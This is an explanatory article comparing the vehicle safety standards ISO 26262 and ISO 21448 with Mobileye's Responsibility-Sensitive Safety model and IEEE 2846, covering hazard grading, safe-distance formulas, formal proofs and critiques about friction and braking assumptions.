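# ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 compared with Mobileye's RSS and IEEE 2846

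## What do ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover, and what do they leave open?

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are international standards for the safety of electronics and automated functions in road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers electronics that fail or contain errors, while ISO 21448 covers functions that endanger people even though nothing has broken. Carmakers and their suppliers apply both standards to everything from emergency braking to a full automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human watching the road, at least under stated conditions. Two further documents concern how a car with an ADS behaves in traffic. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), published in 2017 by the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is a mathematical rule for what counts as safe driving. IEEE 2846-2022 is a standard on the assumptions about other road users that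 are used in such rules.

Both ISO standards come from ISO/TC 22/SC 32, a subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its parent, technical committee 22, handles road vehicles and was reorganised by ISO in 2015. According to *International standardization for road vehicles* (2022), published by the Japanese society of automotive engineers (JSAE), the parent now has eleven subcommittees, and Japan provides the chair and secretariat of SC 32. Much of SC 32's work covers basic parts such as cables, fuses, connectors and ignition parts, but it also has working groups for functional safety, cybersecurity, driving automation and artificial intelligence. ISO lists 165 published standards and 38 participating members for the subcommittee. It also lists the IEEE, the engineers' association behind IEEE 2846, among the organisations with liaison status.

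ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) arranges the parts of an ADS in a "Sense-Plan-Act" model. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance by laser), together with the software that interprets their signals, detect the car's surroundings. Planning software uses this information to choose a manoeuvre, and actuators, chiefly the brakes, steering and drive, carry it out. The planning stage includes the driving policy, which ISO defines as the "strategy and rules defining acceptable actions at the vehicle level".

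Suppose a car brakes too late behind a lorry. If its brakes failed, the cause falls under ISO 26262. If its radar lost the lorry in spray, or if every component worked but the driving policy allowed too short a gap for the speed, the cause falls under ISO 21448. Of these three causes, RSS and IEEE 2846 address only the driving policy.

### Faults: ISO 26262

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. ISO (2018) adapted the series for road vehicles from IEC 61508, a more general standard for safety-related electronics.

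The work begins with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list a system's functions, ask how each could go wrong, and trace the effect on the whole car. Two studies for the American road-safety regulator NHTSA show the procedure in detail. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, examined ordinary brakes and identified nine hazards, including the car slowing down less than it should. To rate those hazards, they drew up 201 driving situations from six variables (speed, road surface, road geometry, manoeuvre, traffic and the presence of pedestrians).

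Each rating has three parts: how badly people would be hurt, how often the car is in the situation, and how well the people involved could still avert the harm. Exposure is easy to misread. It measures how common the driving situation is, and has nothing to do with how often the part fails. The companion study, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, reproduces ISO's classes:

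| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

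The three classes together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade from A to D that sets how strict development must be. ISO publishes the grades as a lookup table, but adding the class numbers gives the same result in every case. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Any lower sum gives "QM" (quality management), which means the carmaker's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

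For example, a car might lose all braking at 120 km/h on a motorway as the traffic ahead slows. A crash at that speed can kill, so severity is S3. Motorway driving is routine, so exposure is E4. The driver might swerve or reach for the parking brake, but few drivers would avoid a crash that way, so controllability is C3. The ratings add up to 10, which makes the hazard ASIL D. Schrade's doctoral thesis on electromechanical brakes similarly concludes that such a system must guarantee at least low decelerations to ASIL D.

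If the fault were milder, so that the brakes responded weakly but a driver could still stop by pressing harder, controllability would be C1. With nothing else changed, the sum would be 8 and the grade would fall to B. Engineers repeat this for every situation and give the hazard the strictest grade they find. The grade also depends on which system they are examining. Becker and colleagues note that an unwanted swerve may get a lower grade when the brakes cause it than when the steering does, because the driver can still steer if the fault is in the brakes.

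Much of the rating therefore depends on the driver, and automation removes the driver. SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4 the system drives without needing anyone to take over, within limited conditions, and at Level 5 it does so everywhere. Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on rating controllability at Levels 4 and 5. They assumed C3 throughout because some designs at those levels have no steering wheel or pedals. Under that assumption, the weak brakes in the last example go from ASIL B to ASIL D, though the brakes are the same.

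Level 2 is also difficult because a driver who should be watching may not be. Brewer and colleagues cite simulator experiments in which less than an hour of automated driving delayed drivers' braking response by 0.8 to 1.5 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels another 27 to 50 metres in that time before it begins to slow. The researchers therefore rated Level 2 twice, once with an engaged driver and once with a disengaged one, and treated the second case as foreseeable misuse.

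After grading the hazards, engineers write a safety goal for each one, a top-level requirement such as keeping a minimum braking force available. Becker and colleagues set eight safety goals for the hydraulic brakes and derived from them 198 more detailed requirements for the control unit, the sensors, the power supply and so on. The remaining parts of the series set out how to meet such requirements. Because hardware fails at random, the standard has developers evaluate metrics of the hardware's architecture and the chance that random failures will violate a safety goal. Software errors are present from the start rather than caused by wear, so developers guard against them through disciplined specification, design and testing, with stricter methods at higher ASILs.

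An ADS with no driver ready to take over has to keep working after a fault, which calls for redundant parts. A lane-centring system, by contrast, can often warn the driver and switch itself off. Brewer and colleagues point out that the requirement to keep working can extend to the brakes and steering that the ADS controls, and that the usual analysis of those systems assumes an attentive driver.

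All of this takes the specification as given. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes how BMW developed its first Level 3 system, gives potholes as an example. If the specification does not require the car to slow for a bad road surface, then driving into a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, so the analysis will not find it and will not produce a safety requirement for it.

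### Danger without a fault: ISO 21448

ISO 21448 addresses that gap. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that is badly specified or performs too poorly, though nothing has broken. The scope clause lists two sources of risk: "the insufficiencies of specification of the intended functionality at the vehicle level" and "the insufficiencies of specification or performance insufficiencies in the implementation" of electrical and electronic elements. ISO calls all of these functional insufficiencies. For example, a radar with too short a range has a performance insufficiency, and a car with no rule for potholes has an insufficiency of specification.

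An insufficiency can cause harm only when something in the scene activates it, which may not happen for years. ISO calls this a triggering condition. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a motorway. The insufficiency is the poor classification, and the triggering condition is the set of circumstances that make this sign look like a car. Whether the hazardous braking injures anyone depends on the rest of the scene, such as whether a car is following close behind.

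People can also contribute to harm by misusing the system. Switching on a motorway function in a town, where it ignores stop signs, is direct misuse and can itself be a triggering condition. Falling asleep while a Level 2 system drives is indirect misuse, because it causes no error in the system but removes the person who would have corrected one. Developers have to consider both kinds if they are reasonably foreseeable. Deliberate abuse and hacking fall outside ISO 21448.

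ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios a car may meet into four areas, according to whether the developers know of the scenario and whether it is hazardous. Area 1 holds known scenarios that are not hazardous, Area 2 known hazardous ones, Area 3 unknown hazardous ones, and Area 4 unknown ones that are not hazardous. The aim is to shrink Areas 2 and 3.

For a known Area 2 scenario such as the road sign, engineers can improve the classifier, bar the function from certain roads, or hand control back to the driver, and then test the scenario again. If the car now handles it safely, the scenario moves into Area 1. Area 3 is harder because nobody can write a test for a scenario nobody has thought of. Developers search for such scenarios with long road tests and simulation, and each one they find moves into Area 2.

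The search for unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3) never finds them all, so the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is low enough. ISO 21448 uses an acceptance criterion, such as a tolerable accident rate taken from traffic statistics, and a validation target, such as an endurance run of a set length without hazardous behaviour. Meeting the target is evidence that the criterion is met. The search continues after release through monitoring of cars on the road.

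This last stage is new in the 2022 edition. Its forerunner, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), covered only the stages up to release and was intended mainly for emergency intervention systems and for driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2. Developers could consider it for higher levels, though it warned that further measures might be necessary. The 2022 edition covers Levels 1 to 5. It also defines "driving policy" and "insufficiency of specification", two terms that matter for the comparison with RSS and are missing from the 2019 list of definitions.

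Whether faults and insufficiencies need two separate standards is debatable. ISO concedes that a functional insufficiency could be regarded as a systematic fault, which ISO 26262 already covers, but holds that the countermeasures differ. Werling and colleagues accept this difference but still object to the split. They argue that keeping two sets of documents consistent takes effort and that the division works only while a driver is present. In their lane-keeping example, a violent jerk of the steering is uncontrollable and needs an ASIL D safeguard, which can be a simple limit on steering force. The driver can correct a gentle drift out of the lane, so it usually rates QM, and road tests under ISO 21448 can show that it is rare enough. Without a driver, the gentle drift is dangerous too. A force limiter cannot stop it, so preventing it depends entirely on perception and control, which must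 be nearly free of faults and perform extremely well. Werling and colleagues are promoting their own framework, but the NHTSA studies' trouble with controllability supports them on this point.

### What the developer still has to supply

Neither standard gives a following distance or a formula by which a car could tell a safe decision from an unsafe one. These are outside the scope of ISO 26262. ISO 21448 comes much closer to the subject, with clauses on specifying the function, finding triggering conditions for planning algorithms and verifying those algorithms. It also defines a "vehicle-level SOTIF strategy" as the set of requirements on the whole car that guides design and testing. Its first example of an insufficient specification is an adaptive cruise control whose headway requirement is incomplete, so that the car fails to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front.

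This example describes the car that brakes late behind the lorry, which ISO plainly counts as a SOTIF problem, but it does not give the distance that would have been safe. The developer has to choose a distance, justify it and test it. ISO 21448 lists Mobileye's paper introducing RSS in its bibliography, so the committee knew of at least one candidate formula, but the listing does not make RSS a requirement.

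ISO 21448 also leaves the numbers for risk open. Its sample acceptance criterion is one accident per "X km", and its sample validation target is a run of "Y" hours. Both depend on the notion of unreasonable risk, which ISO defines as risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral ideas, and an engineer cannot compute that. Some latitude is sensible in a standard that covers both a parking aid and a robotaxi, but it means that two companies can follow ISO 21448 and release cars that keep quite different distances from other vehicles.

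A developer who has chosen a risk target for the whole car must still divide it among the parts. Werling and colleagues regard the lack of clear guidance on this as the most serious gap. ISO 21448 suggests dividing the target from Level 3 upwards but is vague about how to do it. Testing only the finished car is impractical, because a large fleet would need many years to show a very low failure rate.

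Their own method works from the components. In a simplified example, three sensors watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 sample encounters the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate the failure probabilities as p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. The vote fails when two or more sensors fail together:

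p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

They would need about 100,000 stops without a miss to support the same figure by testing only the combined system, a hundred times as much data. The smaller amount is enough only if the sensors fail independently. Heavy rain that blinds the camera and the lidar at once would invalidate the calculation.

### The current revisions

Two newer ISO documents extend the pair. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to machine learning. Werling and colleagues complain that it, too, assumes somebody has already turned the car's risk target into error rates for the AI component. ISO/TS 5083, published in May 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. The work list in *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*, from the British standards body BSI, includes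 two parts of a future ISO 8800 at the proposal stage and a new version of ISO/TS 5083, with drafting due to start in February 2027.

ISO 26262 is being revised for a third edition. Comments on a working draft of its vocabulary closed on 3 March 2026, according to the project page for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*. By autumn, other parts had reached the formal draft stage. On 14 October, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the guidelines, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10*, and BSI opened Parts 7, 8 and 9 to public comment. The scope of the Part 10 draft still excludes "the nominal performance of E/E systems", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing in it is faulty.

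## How does RSS decide whether a car is driving safely?

RSS checks whether the gap between a car and each other road user is large enough to avoid a collision if that road user does the worst it reasonably could. While the gap is large enough, RSS does not restrict how the car drives. Once the gap is too small, the car must brake or stop moving sideways within a fixed time. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* because they thought test driving could not prove a car safe, and because no car can prevent others from hitting it.

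The three researchers, all from Mobileye, base their case against test driving mostly on arithmetic. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. The researchers argue that society will want machines to do a thousand times better, so a car would need about a billion hours of testing. At 30 miles an hour, that is 30 billion miles. Even then, a car that fails once per billion hours on average has roughly a 37% chance of finishing the test without a failure. Any change to the planning software would also mean starting again. They do not think simulation solves the problem, because showing that a simulator reproduces people's reactions to a new driving policy is as hard as validating the policy itself.

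The 30-billion-mile figure assumes that self-driving cars must be a thousand times safer than human drivers, a target the researchers based on airbags and aviation. By the same calculation, testing against ordinary human performance would take about 30 million miles, which a thousand cars could cover in a year at 30,000 miles each.

The other argument, that a car on the road cannot always avoid being hit, is harder to dispute. A car in the middle lane of a motorway can have vehicles in front, behind and on both sides. If one of them swerves into it, it may be unable to avoid a crash, and it can only rule out being in that position by staying off the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim for a car that never causes a crash and that makes up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

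They base this aim on the duty of care in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which expects people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts work out what "reasonable" means case by case, whereas RSS puts numbers on it. The numbers must also leave the car able to drive. A rule that a lane change may never make anyone else slow down would be careful, but a car obeying it would get stuck in heavy traffic. RSS starts from five rules:

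1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way, because other drivers have to give it.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

### The safe following distance

Suppose the lead car brakes hard without warning. The car behind needs a moment to respond and, in the worst case, is speeding up during that moment. It then brakes, perhaps less hard than the lead car. The safe distance d, measured from bumper to bumper, is the gap that just keeps the cars apart until both have stopped:

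d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

If the result is negative, d is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v₂ | Speed of the lead car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Most the rear car accelerates during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| b₁ | Least the rear car brakes after that | 4 m/s² |
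| b₂ | Most the lead car brakes | 8 m/s² |

During the response time, the rear car travels 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s. It needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The lead car stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. The two-second rule, which Mobileye mentions as the human equivalent, gives 40 metres at the rear car's initial speed.

The safe gap depends heavily on the assumed braking figures. If the lead car could brake at 10 m/s², the gap would grow from 43 metres to 48, and if it could stop instantly, to 68. The rear car would then have to treat every moving vehicle ahead as a stationary obstacle. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that to guarantee it never hits anything from behind, a car would have to assume that every vehicle it follows has a race car's brakes. The rear car's own brakes matter even more here. If it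 could count on braking at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the 43-metre gap would shrink to 14. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values.

Two cars heading towards each other in one lane need enough distance between them for both to stop. With the same speeds, response time and acceleration, and with both cars braking at 4 m/s², that distance is 136 metres. RSS expects the car on the wrong side of the road to brake harder, which shortens the distance somewhat.

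### Dangerous situations and proper responses

RSS also defines a safe distance sideways. It assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other for the response time and then brake until neither is moving sideways. A small margin must still remain between them, to allow for the slight wobble of any moving car. For example, if both cars can accelerate and brake sideways at 1 m/s² and respond in half a second, two cars driving parallel need half a metre between them plus the margin. On bends, RSS measures all these distances along and across the lane, as if the road were straight.

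In RSS, a situation is dangerous only when the lengthwise and sideways gaps are both too short. Cars side by side on a motorway never have enough lengthwise gap, and cars in a queue never have enough sideways gap, so what a car must do depends on which gap became too short last. If it was the lengthwise gap, the car behind may accelerate by no more than a during the response time, and must then brake by at least b₁ until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it was the sideways gap, the cars must stop moving towards each other. These limits are called the proper response, and a car is responsible for a crash if it did not keep to them. A driver who cuts in too closely is therefore at fault even if the other car runs into the back of theirs.

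Where two roads cross, cars share no lane along which to measure distance, so RSS relies on priority. Traffic on the main road can drive normally as long as a car on the side road could still stop before the junction. A green light also gives priority, but a driver who has one must still stop for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop.

RSS treats pedestrians in much the same way. Assuming a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², it draws a circle with a radius of 50 centimetres around someone standing in a residential street, and a car must be able to stop outside it. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, a car may pass at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car can still stop, it must stop. If they step out too late for the car to stop, RSS does not hold the car responsible.

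RSS lets a car assume that hidden vehicles keep to a reasonable speed and that a pedestrian behind a parked car will not suddenly run out. Without an assumed limit on the speed of hidden traffic, a car could never pull out beside a building, because it could never rule out a vehicle coming fast enough to hit it.

RSS makes a similar allowance on motorways. Suppose car A follows car B at 30 m/s, and B swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary car, C. To be sure of stopping in time, A would have to stay about 45 metres behind B even if it could brake at 10 m/s², and many drivers keep less than that. RSS therefore lets A assume that B is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead. If B is not, A may hit C without having broken any rule, while B, which did break one, avoids the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether anyone can blame B.

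Rule 5 applies when another road user fails to respond properly. The car predicts what will happen if that road user carries on as before, and looks for a way to brake or swerve that avoids a collision and ends the danger. If it finds a way, the car must take it, as long as it still responds properly to everyone else. According to Mobileye, this can mean crossing a lane line or driving onto the shoulder.

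### The proof and its assumptions

A short proof shows that a car obeying rule 1 never hits the car in front. The car starts from rest at a safe distance. It cannot crash while the gap is safe, because the gap must become too short before it can reach zero. The formula defines the safe distance so that the car still has just enough room to stop at the moment the gap becomes too short. The car then responds properly until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped, it must wait for a safe gap before moving off. Either way, the car continues from a safe distance, so the same reasoning applies to every later dangerous situation.

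When several other cars are nearby, the software calculates an acceleration limit for each and obeys the strictest. This works because the basic responses never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to lane changes, junctions and hidden road users, and conclude that there would be no collisions if everyone on the road followed the rules, an outcome they call "utopia".

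The guarantee for rule 1 holds only if the lead car brakes no harder than b₂ and doesn't roll backwards. The car behind must also respond within ρ and then brake by at least b₁. The proof assumes that b₁ is smaller than b₂, which causes problems later.

The largest assumption is that the car perceives its surroundings correctly. As *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out, nothing guarantees rule 1 if the sensors miss the car ahead. A false detection is also a risk, because it can make the car brake hard in front of someone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle these errors separately from the proof. Like Werling and colleagues, they use a two-out-of-three vote, here among sensing systems built on different technologies, to decide whether a situation is dangerous. If each system misses a danger with probability at most p, and falsely reports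 one with probability at most p, the vote is wrong with probability at most 6cp², where c measures how much the systems tend to fail together. For p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so they think around 10⁵ hours of recorded driving would be enough instead of 10⁹.

The saving again depends on the systems rarely failing together. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that bad weather makes cameras miss objects but makes lidar detect objects that are not there, so the errors should seldom coincide. This is plausible, but they give no measured value for c.

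### Checking the proof by computer

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked the lengthwise rules with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. For two cars travelling in the same direction, they considered where each would stop if the rear car braked at b₁ and the lead car at b₂. They proved that the rear car's stopping point never passes the lead car's as long as the rear car responds properly. They also proved a corresponding result for cars driving towards each other.

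They also showed that both distances are minimal, since any shorter initial gap makes a collision possible under the same assumptions. Strauss and Mitsch then derived a simple controller from the model and translated it into Python, with proofs that these steps preserve safety. For software without such a proof, they generated monitors that compare its behaviour with the model. In one simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that point, early enough for a proper response to have prevented the crash.

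They left the sideways rule for later work because a car can reverse its sideways movement without stopping first, and the existing proof does not carry over easily. Their model of motion also omits tyre friction, which would have required much harder mathematics.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) examines the logic of RSS. It describes a rule as a condition and a proper response. The condition may refer only to present positions and speeds, so a car can check it immediately, but it must guarantee that the response will be safe from then on. Hasuo proved this by hand, without machine checking, for the following-distance rule. The proof assumes that freak events, such as a comet bringing the lead car to a sudden halt, do not happen.

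Hasuo also asks for an argument that the response itself obeys the five rules, since other drivers rely on that when they plan their own moves. For the following-distance rule, this argument is informal, because the five rules are written in everyday language and words like "recklessly" have no mathematical definition.

A full safety proof for an ADS would need a rule for every kind of traffic scene, which Hasuo expects to take enormous effort. In the meantime, RSS can guard a complex planner. The planner drives while the RSS conditions hold, and a simple controller takes over and carries out the proper response when they are about to fail. The planner then needs no proof of its own in scenes that the rules cover. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) develops this design. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends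 the proofs to intersections, using a logic that splits a complicated scene into simpler ones. The same logic can show that a car avoids a crash and that it reaches a goal, such as stopping at a chosen place on the hard shoulder.

### Friction, slopes and unknown brakes

None of these proofs gives the values of b₁ and b₂ for the road the car is on. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) made this their main criticism of RSS in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. They were not hostile to RSS; Weast worked for Intel, which then owned Mobileye, and Intel paid for the research.

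A car can brake only as hard as its tyres grip the road. Water and ice reduce that grip, a downhill slope makes the car harder to stop, and turning uses some of the grip needed for braking. Worn tyres or overheated brakes can also weaken braking. The braking ability of the vehicle in front is even harder to determine, because its owner may have fitted better brakes or tyres. Koopman and colleagues note that most cars are not designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some on public roads probably can.

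The calculated safe distance between two cars travelling at 25 m/s depends on how hard each can brake. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the lead car at no more than 1 g, the distance is about 40 metres. If the rear car is on ice and the lead car has excellent grip, it is 727 metres. A car that always allowed for the second case would leave too large a gap to be useful on a dry road.

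In the earlier example at 20 m/s, the safe gap depends heavily on how hard the car in front can brake. If snow limits both cars to braking and accelerating at 2 m/s², the formula gives 20.5 metres, less than on a dry road, because the lead car also takes much longer to stop. But if the lead car is on a cleared strip and can brake at 8 m/s² while the car behind is still limited to 2 m/s², the safe gap is 95.5 metres. Koopman and colleagues describe a case like this, in which the lead car brakes in cleared tyre tracks while the car behind has slipped slightly to one side, onto ice.

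Koopman and colleagues also found collisions that the formula misses. It compares only where the cars stop, which is enough as long as the lead car has the better brakes. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the lead car at no more than 4, with the other values as in the table. The rear car stops so quickly that the formula gives a safe gap of zero. Yet it closes in by 2.4 metres before its braking takes effect, so with any smaller gap the cars collide before they stop. Koopman and colleagues add a term for this case. The original theorem is still correct, because it assumes that the rear car's braking, b₁, is smaller than the lead car's, b₂. But a developer who adjusts the values for a lorry in front with poor brakes can easily break that assumption.

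Adjusting the values is still the obvious answer, and the 2017 paper already allows different ones for wet roads, ice and snow. Koopman and colleagues propose adjusting them by dividing the conditions a car is designed for, called its operational design domain (ODD), into many small sets called micro-ODDs. One might be flat, dry motorway and another a hill with patches of ice. Engineers prove the car safe within each set, using the worst values that can occur there, and the car switches between sets as conditions change. It can also switch in advance, for instance before a bridge in near-freezing weather, or slow down after a ball rolls into the street because a child may follow.

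This keeps the proofs intact and the gaps reasonable, but the car's safety depends on choosing the right set. Koopman and colleagues accept that the uncertainty remains, but argue that it is easier to manage in one place than spread through the equations.

Estimating friction while driving has a similar weakness. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers a learned component that estimates the grip under the lead car to set b₂. If the estimate is too low, the software underestimates how hard the lead car can brake and leaves too small a gap. A cautious estimate therefore assumes poor grip for one's own car and good grip for the car in front, which brings back the long distances that estimating friction was meant to avoid.

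*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested adjustable limits in a driving simulator. Every two seconds, a model used images to classify the road as dry, wet or snowy and to judge the visibility. The software then looked up a friction value for the surface and added distance if visibility was poor. In the hardest test, the lead car braked sharply to a stop. On snow, a controller that always assumed dry-road friction succeeded in 9 of 18 runs, while the adjustable one succeeded in all 18.

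On snow, the fixed controller failed by sliding out of its lane, not by causing rear-end crashes. It left enough room to stop but braked and steered harder than the snow allowed. The original RSS rules limit braking and sideways movement separately, whereas Yang and colleagues made the two share the available grip, much as Koopman and colleagues' point about bends would suggest. The test was easier than a real winter road in one important respect, because Yang and colleagues had matched the friction values to the simulator. A car that recognised snow therefore also had an almost exact measure of how slippery it was.

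## What does IEEE 2846 require, and how does it differ from RSS?

IEEE 2846-2022 requires the developer of an ADS to consider a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users may move, such as how hard the vehicle in front might brake. RSS also needs such assumptions, and it uses them to define a safe distance and a proper response. IEEE 2846 contains neither, so a developer can conform to it without using RSS. The original aim of the IEEE 2846 project was much closer to RSS.

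### From a formal model to a list of assumptions

Intel announced the project in December 2019, with its engineer Jack Weast as chair. The announcement, in TelecomTV's *IEEE to define a formal model for safe automated vehicle decision-making*, promised "a formal rules-based mathematical model" and a method for testing cars against it. Intel offered RSS as the starting point and expected a first version within a year.

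The plan began to change at the first meeting, in January 2020. Intel presented RSS, and Nvidia presented a rival formal model, Safety Force Field. According to the minutes, published by IEEE (2020), Intel had patents on its model and Nvidia had applied for some. Someone proposed agreeing on reasonable assumptions separately from any model, since nearly all formal models need them. Weast, Koopman and engineers from Uber and Waymo were among those who took on narrowing the project's scope.

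By June 2020 the project had a new title, "Assumptions for Models in Safety-Related Automated Vehicle Behavior". In its first status report, the group still planned to define one example model that met the standard (IEEE, 2020). Over the following months it gained new members, including the self-driving companies Aurora and Nuro and the American standards institute NIST (IEEE, 2021). It also compared RSS, Safety Force Field, Rulebooks (which ranks driving rules by priority) and other models. The comparison became a non-binding list of features that the models share. Some, such as defining "proper responses", are familiar from RSS.

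IEEE approved the standard in March 2022 and published it in April (IEEE, 2022). Weast stepped down soon afterwards, and IEEE named Francesca Favaro of Waymo as acting chair in its June status report (IEEE, 2022). By January 2023 Kevin Gay of Uber was chair and Favaro vice chair, although IEEE still listed the group under its old "Formal Model" name (IEEE, 2023). It is now called the ADS Behavioral Safety working group. In May 2026 IEEE listed Favaro as interim chair (IEEE, 2026). The eight voting members listed were Aurora, Denso, Fortellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox, and did not include Intel or Mobileye.

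### Scenarios and bounds

The standard applies to safety-related models, meaning representations of safe driving that rest on assumptions about other road users. A model can be an equation, a set of rules or a whole driving policy. The assumptions must cover reasonably foreseeable behaviour, which the standard defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition excludes freak events but sets no minimum rate.

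An IEEE (2022) overview from the January before the standard was published lists seven scenarios. In each, the developer has to consider limits on the motion of vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, as far as they apply. The limits concern properties such as speed, acceleration, braking, direction and response time.

| Scenario | Limits to consider for the other road user |
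|---|---|
| Following another road user | Hardest braking |
| Driving next to another road user | Highest sideways speed and acceleration, longest response time |
| Driving between two road users | For the one behind: hardest acceleration, gentlest braking, longest response time |
| A vulnerable road user crossing the road | Highest speed, quickest change of direction, longest response time |
| Meeting an oncoming road user | Hardest acceleration, gentlest braking, widest drift within the lane |
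| Intersection with everyone visible | Hardest and gentlest braking, quickest change of direction, longest response time |
| Intersection with hidden road users | Hardest braking, quickest change of direction, hardest acceleration forwards and sideways |

The overview describes all but the first of these lists as samples, so the standard itself may require more. The limits are chosen to cover movements that could bring the other road user closer to the car, such as braking by a vehicle ahead or sideways movement by a vehicle alongside. Developers can combine the seven scenarios to describe more complicated traffic.

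In the car-following scenario, nobody is behind the car, and it can still avoid hitting the road user ahead without an emergency manoeuvre. The developer has to consider one limit, the hardest braking of the road user ahead, which is b₂ in the RSS distance formula. The car measures the two speeds, v₁ and v₂. IEEE 2846 doesn't cover the other three values (the response time ρ, the acceleration a and the braking b₁) because they describe the car itself, and the standard covers only other road users.

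In the scenario with vehicles both in front and behind, the developer has to consider the rear vehicle's longest response time, hardest acceleration and gentlest braking. These are the same three values, ρ, a and b₁, applied to another road user's vehicle.

Suppose a car needs three seconds to pull out and clear an intersection where a building, a hill or a parked bus blocks the view. A hidden vehicle approaching at a steady 50 km/h would travel 42 metres in that time, or 51 metres if it accelerated at 2 m/s². A developer who ignored acceleration might let the car pull out in front of a vehicle 45 metres away.

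This calculation also needs the hidden vehicle's starting speed, which the car cannot measure. Speed appears in the overview's diagram of the scenario, but the sample list sets no limit on it. RSS supplies a limit by letting the car assume that hidden traffic keeps to a reasonable speed.

### What the standard leaves to the developer

IEEE 2846 names the limits but does not set their values or specify how the car should act once the developer has chosen them. At the hidden intersection, the car could wait, creep forward or go. In the car-following scenario, two developers could both assume that the lead vehicle brakes at up to 8 m/s² and still keep different gaps, for example because one uses RSS and the other Safety Force Field. A white paper by IEEE (2023), *Example Applications of IEEE Std 2846-2022 to Formal Safety-Related Models*, shows how several formal models use such assumptions.

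The overview suggests methods for checking conformity, ranging from formal proof and simulation to tests on public roads, but it sets no pass or fail criteria for any scenario. In its example, one part of the software plans the car's path and another monitors whether the plan takes the assumptions into account. This kind of check shows that a limit is in the design, but not that the developer chose a sensible value.

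According to the working group's home page, IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the standard also does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system in all scenarios.

### Where the numbers can come from

Weast wanted regulators to choose the values. In the IEEE SA interview *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles*, he compared them to speed limits, which governments already set for each road. In January 2022 the overview found only two figures in regulation that might serve as precedents. One comes from the UN rules for automated lane keeping, which treat any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. That figure describes the automated car's own braking, so it is a poor guide to what other vehicles might do.

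The other figure comes from a German rule for automated vehicles and fits the car-following scenario exactly. The rule lets developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². That is slightly above 1 g, which Koopman and colleagues think most cars are not designed to exceed. With this limit and the other values from the earlier RSS example, the safe gap at 50 km/h is 27 metres.

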